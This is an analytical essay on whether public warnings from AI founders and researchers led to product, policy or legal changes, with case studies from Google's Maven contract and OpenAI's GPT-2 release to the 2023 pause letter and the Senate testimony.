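# What public warnings from AI founders and builders have changed in practice

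## What counts as a warning by a builder, and what counts as a change

Since the mid-2010s, founders, executives and researchers at artificial intelligence companies have warned in public that the systems they build could harm users or society. They have signed open letters, testified to legislatures, published essays and resigned. Some asked governments for regulation, and some asked their own employers to slow down. Supporters regard them as best placed to know the dangers. Critics suspect the warnings are advertising, because saying a product could threaten the world makes it sound powerful and worth buying. They also suspect regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Both camps argue mostly about motive, but evidence can partly show whether anything changed after the warnings.

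A builder is a founder, executive, researcher or engineer who makes AI systems, or recently did. A public warning is a builder's statement, made outside the company, that AI systems may harm users or society. These definitions exclude internal memos and philosophers who have never worked on AI systems. A change in practice is an observable change to a product, a company rule or a law.

Some forms of warning demand much more of the speaker than others. Adding a name to a letter with hundreds of signatures takes a minute. Testimony and long essays take more work and expose the speaker to questions, but an executive who testifies usually keeps the same job. A researcher who resigns gives up a salary and often shares. Executives can also give up revenue by refusing a contract on safety grounds, and founders can close a product.

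Outcomes can be ranked too, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Attention: press coverage, hearings, public debate.
2. A promise, including the voluntary commitment, which is a public promise by a company that no law enforces.
3. A company rule: a written policy that staff must follow, and that the company can rewrite.
4. A product change that users or outside testers can observe.
5. A binding law, which a regulator or court can enforce and the company cannot repeal.

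Only the last three are changes in practice. The order is loose, since a feeble statute can matter less than a good default setting.

### Leaving, objecting and paying for it

The usual terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave, which is exit, or stay and object, which is voice. People tend to object less when leaving is easy. Hirschman used this to explain the conformism that observers had long noticed in Americans, arguing that people who can always move somewhere else have little reason to get into trouble where they are. The same could be true of an engineer with three job offers. Loyalty matters because it keeps people in an organisation long enough to object, though it can also keep them there too long. Hirschman's examples include unhappy senior officials who did not resign over the Vietnam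 War.

At first Hirschman assumed that exit generally required no sacrifice, unless loyalty got in the way, while voice took time and effort. That fits a shopper changing brands better than an employee with shares at stake. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* assumes that both require sacrifice. In this model, an organisation's leaders can prevent departures by choosing a different policy, and members who have made the sacrifice needed for a say in policy share the benefit of avoiding the losses that departures would cause. Voice is then worth most to people whose departure would hurt. A public resignation letter combines exit and voice, but its writer can no longer threaten to leave.

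What a listener can learn from a statement also depends on what the speaker loses by making it. A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. It is a costly signal if it is backed by a loss that an insincere speaker would be unlikely to accept.

Suppose two engineers are considering announcing that their company's product is dangerous. The first believes it is, and would pay up to $2 million to have the public take the danger seriously. The second doesn't believe it, but would gain attention and speaking fees worth $200,000. If the announcement costs them nothing, both will make it, so a listener who thought 30% of such speakers were sincere will still think so afterwards.

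Now suppose that anyone who speaks out forfeits $1 million in shares. The sincere engineer still comes out $1 million ahead by her own reckoning, so she speaks, while the insincere one would lose $800,000 overall and keeps quiet. Only sincere engineers would then speak. In practice, some insincere engineers would speak anyway, because they miscalculate or are rich enough not to mind the loss. If one in ten does, the listener's estimate that the speaker is sincere rises from 30% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10), or about 81%.

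How much a listener can learn from a warning depends on how much money the engineer loses by giving it. If speaking costs $100,000, both engineers speak and the listener learns nothing. If it costs $3 million, neither speaks. The relevant figure is the net loss, so an engineer who forfeits $1 million but collects a $900,000 signing bonus from a rival should be treated as having lost $100,000. The loss bears only on whether she believes what she says, and she may be sincere but wrong about the product. Whether real audiences reason this way is a question for the psychology of source credibility.

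### Four checks on cause

A change that follows a warning may have nothing to do with it. Four questions, the attribution checks, help to sort the cases:

1. Was this change asked for? A company under criticism often does something adjacent to the demand.
2. Did the decision-maker cite the warning? A citation is good evidence. Silence is weaker evidence the other way, because executives have little reason to credit their critics.
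3. What else could have caused it? Lawsuits, investors, competitors, scandals and customers all push on the same decisions.
4. Did it last?

Tristan Harris's campaign against digital distraction is a useful test case because both his demands and the eventual products are on record. However, it predates the AI chatbots of the 2020s, and Harris built email and web software rather than AI.

In February 2013, Harris, then at Google, sent about ten colleagues a 141-slide presentation arguing that a handful of designers at three companies were steering the attention of millions of people, and that their products exploited known human weaknesses, such as the pull of unpredictable rewards. According to the transcript in Marsden's *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing*, he wanted fewer interruptions, notifications batched into digests by default, enough friction for users to pause before acting,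 and a team to set standards for design ethics.

Harris (2017) recalled in *Questioning What You Do* that he had expected to be fired. But the next morning he found 150 people viewing the slides at once, rising to 450 later that day, and staff brought them up with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, in three meetings. An executive gave Harris a position studying the ethics of persuasion, and he chose the title "design ethicist". Newton reported in *Google’s new focus on well-being started five years ago with this presentation* that tens of thousands of employees eventually saw the slides. Little direct action followed, although former employees told Newton that colleagues often invoked the presentation in internal arguments over features.

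All of this happened inside the company, so it was not yet a public warning. Harris left in 2016 to run a nonprofit, Time Well Spent (later the Center for Humane Technology), and took the argument to the public. In May 2018 Google announced tools for limiting phone use, and Apple announced Screen Time on 4 June.

Google does fairly well on the first check. Google's *Technology for today's world* describes a dashboard of phone use, time limits on apps, a "Wind down" mode for bedtime and a daily digest of YouTube notifications. These resemble the 2013 requests. The one large difference is that Harris wanted digests by default, while YouTube's digest is an option users must find and choose.

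The specific request to Apple came from shareholders. JANA Partners, an activist investment firm, and CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, together owned about $2 billion of Apple shares. In an open letter that January, JANA Partners and CalSTRS (2018) asked for a committee of experts, support for research, better parental controls, an explanation of those controls to parents, and a senior executive to oversee the issue, with annual progress reports. Apple initially replied that it "has always looked out for kids" (Fortune, *Apple Says It Looks Out for Kids*, 2018). Five months later it delivered the controls. Apple's *iOS 12 introduces new features to reduce interruptions and manage Screen Time* (2018) lists activity reports, app limits and scheduled downtime that parents can set for a child, but no expert committee or annual report.

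Neither company credited Harris. Google declined to comment to Newton on the presentation. Its article *The search for JOMO* (the joy of missing out) traces the tools to the company's own user research. Its researchers say they noticed complaints about notifications as early as 2015, made small changes such as bundling notifications, and later shadowed 19 people in the United States and Switzerland. Apple pointed to the parental controls it had offered since 2008. The campaigners, however, saw their own influence. Center for Humane Technology's *An Important Turning Point for the Tech Industry* told supporters that their pressure "has made a direct difference". On the day of Apple's announcement, Rosenstein, Mastagni and colleagues (2018) wrote for the investors in *NEW Letter from JANA Partners and CALSTRS to APPLE INC* that Apple "took a huge step" in meeting the investors' challenge.

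Builders' warnings reached Apple's board by one documented route, the investors' January letter. The investors did not name Harris, but they cited technology insiders who had admitted that social media was made to be addictive. They also noted that the original designers of the iPhone interface and Apple's design chief had worried publicly about overuse.

There are many other possible causes. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook users' data, had broken two months before Google's announcement. *Time Well Spent* (Jorge, Amaral and de Matos Alves, 2022) places the 2018 tools after an intense backlash against the power of technology companies. Google's commercial position had also changed. Chris Messina, a former colleague of Harris, told Newton that Google's leaders were preoccupied with Facebook in 2013, so it was a bad time to propose that people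 spend less time on Google. Observers quoted by TheStreet (2018) thought the investors had picked Apple because it was likely to respond, and the investors acknowledged that Apple might already have started work.

Harris said in a 2019 Associated Press interview, carried by Sentinel Colorado, that "doing it from the inside didn't do anything" before the culture caught up. He trusted outside pressure more, including from shareholders. The timing mostly supports his view. Google did little for years while his slides circulated, and Google and Apple both acted within months once investors, the press and a scandal added pressure for change. The slides may well have influenced what Google built, but there is little evidence that they affected when Google built it. For Apple, the evidence is stronger that investors caused the change.

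In 2019 Google's *Find your balance with new Digital Wellbeing tools* reported that people who used Wind Down cut their nightly phone use by 27% on average, though people who switch on such a mode presumably want to cut down already. By 2026 the Digital Wellbeing tools were still on Android phones and looked much as they had in 2018, according to 9to5Google's *Google has ignored Android’s Digital Wellbeing tools for years, so what’s next?* (2026), a critical opinion piece whose author could bypass an app timer in a couple of taps. Google added Pause Point that year, which interrupts the use of distracting apps, but Android Authority's *Android 17's new distraction-killer is a Pixel 11 exclusive, Google confirms* (2026) reported that it was limited to Google's newest phones. Harris's campaign was thus one of several causes of a real product change, but the tools are optional and easy to ignore.

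### How unusual it is to say anything

What large companies routinely publish about AI risk is a better baseline for builders' warnings than media coverage, which features builders who warn so heavily that their behaviour can look normal. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and checked them against a catalogue of 24 AI risks. A language model did the first pass of screening and coding, and people reviewed its classifications. The researchers also emailed the 178 companies for which they had contact details to invite corrections, and 16 answered.

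Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. To estimate the figure for the top 1,000, the researchers counted each company in the random sample nine times, since those 100 companies represented the other 900. They estimated that 62% acknowledged no AI risk, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%.

Any public statement that recognised a risk as existing or relevant counted as an acknowledgement, even a sentence in an annual report that described no response from the company. Warnings that a builder resigns over are presumably much rarer. However, many of the companies that acknowledged no risks have little to do with making AI. The 25 companies in the top 100 that mine, farm, build or manufacture goods other than electronics, chemicals and drugs acknowledged an average of 0.6 risks each.

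Founders have their own reasons to stay silent. Before joining Google, Harris ran a start-up whose stated purpose was to help people learn, but whose customers paid it to increase the time people spent on their websites. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, Harris (2017) said he could not admit the gap between that purpose and what customers paid for while a team of 12 and their families depended on him. He and some other founders formed a confidential "Doubt Club" because they felt unsafe voicing such thoughts anywhere else.

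The 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, were more forthcoming, acknowledging an average of 8.1 risks. Eleven of them mentioned discrimination, but only two mentioned misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against the goals of the people who design or use them. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the danger of developers racing one another at the expense of safety, although a panel of 272 experts had ranked it among the most severe risks. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, where founders and staff have talked about both dangers for years, because neither had publicly traded shares when Saeri and colleagues drew it.

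## 2015 to 2022: founders' letters, staff protests and cautious releases

The Future of Life Institute, a young nonprofit that later hosted the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training, published an open letter about AI in January 2015. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, reported over 70 early signatories, and the total later passed 11,000. Many were builders, including all three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX; and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who co-founded OpenAI that December.

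The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is mild. Its signatories thought AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, mentioned "potential pitfalls", and recommended more research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do". They did not ask companies to change their products or governments to pass laws.

Musk gave the institute $10 million within days, citing the researchers' warning. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, added $1.186 million and said the first round would distribute about $6 million of Musk's money. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 projects won funding, including three on how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control and $1.5 million for a research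 centre run by Oxford and Cambridge.

The signatories had requested this, and Musk, the donor, cited them. But he may well have given the money without the letter. He had signed it himself, had been calling AI dangerous since 2014, and donated after a conference on the subject that the institute had held in Puerto Rico that month. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere. It noted that deep learning, the technique behind nearly all later frontier models, was somewhat under-represented among the winners, perhaps because some strong applicants withdrew over the small budgets. The grants helped establish AI safety as an academic field, but they did not change any product, company rule or law.

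### The weapons letters and the UN

The next letter made a specific demand. In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argues that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials, so once a major power built them they would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators. The researchers also had their own interest in a ban, since they feared that such weapons would turn the public against AI in general.

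Two years later, company founders joined in. Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), a press release, announced that 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries wanted the UN to ban the weapons. The letter itself is vaguer, as Fortune (2017) noted at the time. In Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", without using the word "ban". Musk signed, as did Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind.

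Toby Walsh, the Australian professor who helped to organise both letters, said that the 2015 one had pushed the issue up the UN's agenda and helped to begin formal talks. In December 2016, 123 countries agreed to start those talks under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. But countries had already met under the same treaty to discuss the subject in April 2015, three months before the letter, as Communications of the ACM (2015) reported, and humanitarian groups had been campaigning since 2013. At most, the researchers sped up a process that others had started. The 2017 letter cannot have caused the formal talks, because the founders began it by welcoming them. The founders also expressed regret that the first meeting, due that day, had been cancelled because some states had not paid their UN contributions.

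As of late 2026 there is no ban. The treaty's 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. At a conference in Geneva that November, a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed on the last night. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty on such weapons, but most of the account comes from the drafts themselves. By about two in the morning the majority had retreated to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

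Russia was the most open opponent of binding rules. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and European diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. An expert group will report in 2028. The UN's disarmament chief called this outcome a "significant achievement", as quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, called it an "empty agreement" in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) and urged governments to move the issue to another forum.

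The founders gave up almost nothing by signing these letters, and some of their later conduct shows how little the letters bound them. In 2018 Musk also signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons (Tangermann, *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*). In February 2026 Bloomberg revealed that SpaceX and Musk's AI company, xAI, were competing for a $100 million Pentagon prize to build voice-controlled software for drone swarms. Later stages run from "target-related awareness and sharing" to "launch to termination", and a defence official had spoken of the system's lethality (Manson, *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*). Whether this breaks the pledge depends on who would decide to fire, which is not public. Musk's companies did not comment. OpenAI had a smaller part in the same contest, limited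 to turning commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions.

### Project Maven

Google staff objected to a contract that their employer had already signed, and they could refuse to do the work. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software to find and label objects such as vehicles and people in the footage. Google joined later that year, supplying its TensorFlow machine-learning tools and helping adapt them to drone video. It did not announce the work, which became public when Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses". Many employees thought the military could use the same labels to choose targets.

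In April the *New York Times* published a letter in which staff told Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". The letter had about 3,100 signatures at the time and eventually over 4,000. The signatories demanded that Google cancel Maven, and that it publish and enforce a policy never to build warfare technology. In May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning in protest. In Hirschman's terms, these few employees were backing the voice of thousands with exit.

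On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. On 7 June Pichai published the AI Principles, which listed four kinds of AI that Google would not build, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

Both measures came close to what staff had asked for but fell short. Google finished the contract instead of cancelling it, and Pichai said the company would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Greene reportedly told the meeting that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Google had a financial incentive to continue, however. The initial contract was worth perhaps $15 million, but leaked emails showed that executives hoped for as much as $250 million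 a year from such work. Journalists and outside academics added pressure, though much of their material came from the staff. The evidence that builders caused a change is stronger here than in any other case from these years.

For a while the principles had an effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit them. It also admitted it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. By December 2022 it was one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

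On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of excluded uses, including weapons and surveillance, from its AI principles. The pledge had lasted just under six years and eight months. In a blog post, Hassabis, by then head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead. They promised human oversight and respect for international law instead. Hassabis had signed the founders' letter of 2017. He could argue that he had opposed only weapons outside human control, but the principles had also ruled out many weapons with a human in charge. In July 2025 Google was among four AI companies to receive Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic, another of the four, fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 over limits on military use.

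Google could delete the pledge because it was only a company rule. It risked little by doing so because its staff had lost much of their power to object. Its parent company had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, which made walking out riskier, and in April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. *Time* reported that about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter that May asking the company to drop its military contracts, and that by August they had received no meaningful response. Google's decision not to renew its Maven contract did last, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data-analysis company Palantir.

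### GPT-2

With GPT-2, the company that gave the warning also controlled the product. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI said that it would withhold this version because people could use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse. It released only the smallest version at first, then larger ones in stages:

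| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the newly released version |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

The delay gave researchers time to test whether the fear was justified. Cornell researchers asked people in a survey how credible they found the model's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72, so holding back the full model kept only slightly more credible text from the public. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

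That could mean the delay worked, but it seems more likely that OpenAI had overestimated the danger of this particular model, even if it was right about where the technology was going. Two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full model in August, for what they estimated was about $50,000 of computing, and no wave of misuse followed.

Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear while preventing other scientists from checking its work. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". OpenAI had indeed briefed journalists in advance, and headlines around the world described an AI too dangerous to release. But OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. A company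 interested only in publicity would also have had little reason to pay for research that might show the danger was small.

The first two attribution checks are easy to pass because OpenAI both issued the warning and made the decision. It is harder to rule out other explanations for the caution. In March 2019, a month after the announcement, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and secrecy began to have commercial value. It never released the weights of GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, but sold access over the internet. OpenAI said it did this because the sales would pay for research, few customers could run so large a model themselves, and it could cut off anyone who misused the service. Staged release ended after nine months, but controlled access became OpenAI's normal practice, at least partly because it made money. After GPT-2, OpenAI did not release the weights of another language model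 until August 2025.

### Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in a dispute over whether she could publish a paper on the dangers of large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. She wrote it in 2020 with colleagues inside and outside the company, and it later appeared as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that training such models used a great deal of energy, that the models picked up prejudices from text scraped from the internet, and that fluent output would fool people into thinking a machine understood them. They wanted developers to weigh these problems before building a model and to document their training data carefully.

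Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She replied with conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree a date to leave. On 2 December she announced that Google had fired her, but Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, told staff that the paper had not met the company's standards because it ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient. Nearly 2,700 Google employees and over 4,000 outsiders signed a protest letter demanding an explanation and a commitment to academic freedom.

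Pichai apologised that the episode had led some employees to question their place at Google, and promised a review. In February 2021, after the review, Dean announced that Google would adopt new procedures for sensitive departures, assign more staff to retaining employees, tie senior executives' pay partly to diversity goals, and streamline its approval of research papers. Google did not publish the review's findings. On the day of the announcement, it fired Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led the ethics team with Gebru, for moving company files out of its systems.

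The protest almost certainly caused these changes, since Google announced them as the outcome of a review of Gebru's exit. But most concerned how Google treated its employees, and none addressed the paper's argument about language models. The change to how papers were approved came closest to the protesters' demands, though a faster process does not guarantee academic freedom. Reuters had reported that December that Google was telling some researchers to "strike a positive tone" in papers on sensitive subjects. Outsiders can't easily tell how long the internal procedures lasted. Google dropped its targets for hiring from under-represented groups in February 2025, the same week it dropped the weapons pledge.

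The attempt to stop the paper made it famous. It might otherwise have had a few hundred specialist readers, but it became one of the most cited criticisms of language models. In 2021 Gebru founded an independent research institute, which could criticise technology companies without their permission but had no say over what they built.

### Founding a competitor

Other dissatisfied builders founded companies that made frontier AI themselves. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. That December Altman, Musk, Sutskever and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that would work for the benefit of humanity, with $1 billion in pledges.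 Computing turned out to be expensive, and in 2019 OpenAI's profit-making arm took $1 billion from Microsoft.

Dario Amodei did the same. He had helped Open Philanthropy review the 2015 grant applications, and later ran research at OpenAI, where he worked on GPT-2. In late 2020 he and several colleagues left, and in 2021 they launched Anthropic with $124 million from investors. Amodei later said that arguing with somebody else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. Musk, who had quit OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023. Worry about one laboratory had thus led to the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

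The founders' argument can be sound. Suppose an existing company is bound to build a dangerous technology, with a 10% chance of disaster. A more careful newcomer would have a 4% chance of disaster and a one-in-three chance of building it first. The newcomer's entry then lowers the overall risk to 8% (2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 4%). But a competitor also makes everyone hurry. If that haste adds more than two percentage points to the risk, whoever wins, the newcomer has raised the overall risk. The argument also depends on the founders being as careful as they believe they are. If they turn out to be no more careful than the company they distrusted, their entry only adds haste, which raises the risk.

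There is little evidence on either side. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies within eight months. This may be the influence Anthropic's founders wanted, but the British government was also asking all the leading companies for such policies at the time. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up the competition. This was a sacrifice, but it did not hold the field back for long. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Google rushed to respond, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

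## 2023: the pause letter, the extinction statement and requests for regulation

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2015 and 2017 letters, organised another with a far more specific demand. ChatGPT was less than four months old, and OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose it if companies would not agree quickly. Work on existing systems could continue, and laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could check. OpenAI had written a month earlier that it might "at some point" be important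 to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied that the point was "now".

The letter's second list of requests got less attention. The signatories wanted regulators dedicated to AI, official tracking of powerful models and large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify AI-generated content, audits, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Governments later adopted some of these measures, but no laboratory agreed to the pause.

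The Future of Life Institute lists 31,810 signatures on its pause letter. Early signers included Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors by the end of March, and admitted that someone had added false names after the text leaked early. The Decoder reported that three DeepMind researchers also signed. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic did not sign, and hardly anyone else could have carried out the pause.

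Kahn pointed out that the letter did not define "powerful" or explain how anyone would verify a pause. The institute's answer to the first problem was to limit the computation in a training run. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who ran an AI company, called the moratorium "a terrible idea." He thought that only governments could enforce it, and that having them halt technologies they did not understand would set an awful precedent. Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper, objected that the real harms came from people concentrating power and polluting the information others rely on, and had never been about AI being too powerful.

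### What the companies did during the six months

Altman said in April that he agreed with parts of the letter but that it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Business Insider. He pointed out that OpenAI had spent over six months studying GPT-4's safety before releasing it. He also said an early version of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and he told the Senate on 16 May that the company had no plans to start within the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). A Morgan Stanley analysis in February had concluded from chip sales that training had begun.

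Altman described the timing as OpenAI's existing plan. If he was telling the truth, OpenAI did roughly what the signatories wanted, but not because of the letter. He also thought the pressing safety problems came from what OpenAI was adding to GPT-4, such as tools that let it browse the web and run code. The letter would have allowed all of these additions.

Google went ahead, merging its two AI laboratories in April and announcing in May that it was training Gemini, a model meant to compete with GPT-4. In December it presented the finished model and reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Kahn it was helpful that people were beginning to debate different approaches to safety. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and in September, three days after the proposed six-month pause would have ended, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4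 billion in the company. A year after the letter, the institute's director concluded in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the companies had not paused and "if anything they have sped up".

Musk had already founded a new AI company when the letter appeared. A Nevada state filing gives 9 March 2023 as the founding date of X.AI, according to IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023). He unveiled xAI in July with a team of 12 men, including himself. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI board member, said he looked "a little bit askance" at Musk's backing a pause while speeding up his own work, as quoted by Metz and McBride (2023) in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*. Hoffman had a competing interest as a co-founder of the AI company Inflection. xAI's first model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4, so training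 it would not have broken the pause. The pause would therefore have given Musk six months to catch up without restricting his own work. His signature is thus little evidence that he was sincere, though he may well have been.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, citing privacy law and the lack of any check on users' ages. OpenAI added an age check and a form that let people object to the use of their data for training, and the service returned in Italy on 28 April. The regulator had used existing law to get visible changes to the product within a month, without needing a warning from anyone who built AI.

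### What the signatories expected

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first 100 signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

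Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, the head of a small research company, didn't believe that any signatory had expected one. Most did not share the letter's fears of an apocalypse. They were more worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, and companies releasing systems they did not understand. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

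People signed the pause letter to get the attention of developers, governments or the public. Some wanted to help developers, who they thought were trapped in a race; the neuroethicist Peter Reiner said that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others wanted to reach governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said it would take regulators, not a thousand signatures, to make a difference. Many just wanted the public to notice.

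The sample is small, and the people who agreed to talk may differ from those who ignored the email. Most were academics, so the study provides little evidence about builders at the large companies. Struckman and Kupiec did most of the interviews in late April and early May, when it was already clear that nobody was pausing. People who had hoped for a pause in March may have remembered being more realistic than they were.

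In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, said "the central hope" was that companies would pause and coordinate. That September, its president, Max Tegmark, said he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down (Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). The two statements are compatible, since he could hope for a pause without expecting one, but the aim he emphasised afterwards was the one the letter had achieved.

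### Hinton and the extinction statement

On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google after ten years. Hinton, who was 75, had done much of the research on neural networks that made modern AI possible. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He had not signed the pause letter and told Reuters that a pause was unrealistic. He wanted much more work on how to keep AI under control.

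Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google was weaker evidence of his sincerity than it looked, because he gave up little by leaving. He was past the usual retirement age, said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, and had sold his start-up to Google for $44 million in 2013. But he no longer had a product to promote, and nobody could credibly say that he didn't understand the technology. Google did not visibly change any product or rule in response.

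Four weeks later, on 30 May, Hinton was the first name listed on a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Its single sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the leading companies signed. The signatories, according to the Future of Life Institute, include Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and three other co-founders of Anthropic, and two co-founders of xAI. Meta's leaders did not sign, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, has called such fears "complete B.S."

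The chief executives who had ignored the pause letter could sign the extinction statement because it did not ask them to do anything. Critics thought it even helped them by making their products sound powerful. The lack of a specific request also makes the first attribution check useless, because almost any later policy could be counted as a response. But the statement did give politicians a sentence to quote, signed by the people who ran the companies.

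### Altman asks for licences, then opposes them

Altman had been much more specific two weeks earlier. On 16 May he told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold, according to *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Asked for details, he proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, safety standards that models would have to pass, and independent audits. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

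Several senators liked the idea of an agency, including the Democrats Richard Durbin and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Durbin said he could not remember when companies had last come to "plead with us to regulate them", The Decoder reported. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a bipartisan plan in September that included licences for advanced general-purpose models. The plan closely matched Altman's request, but Congress never passed it.

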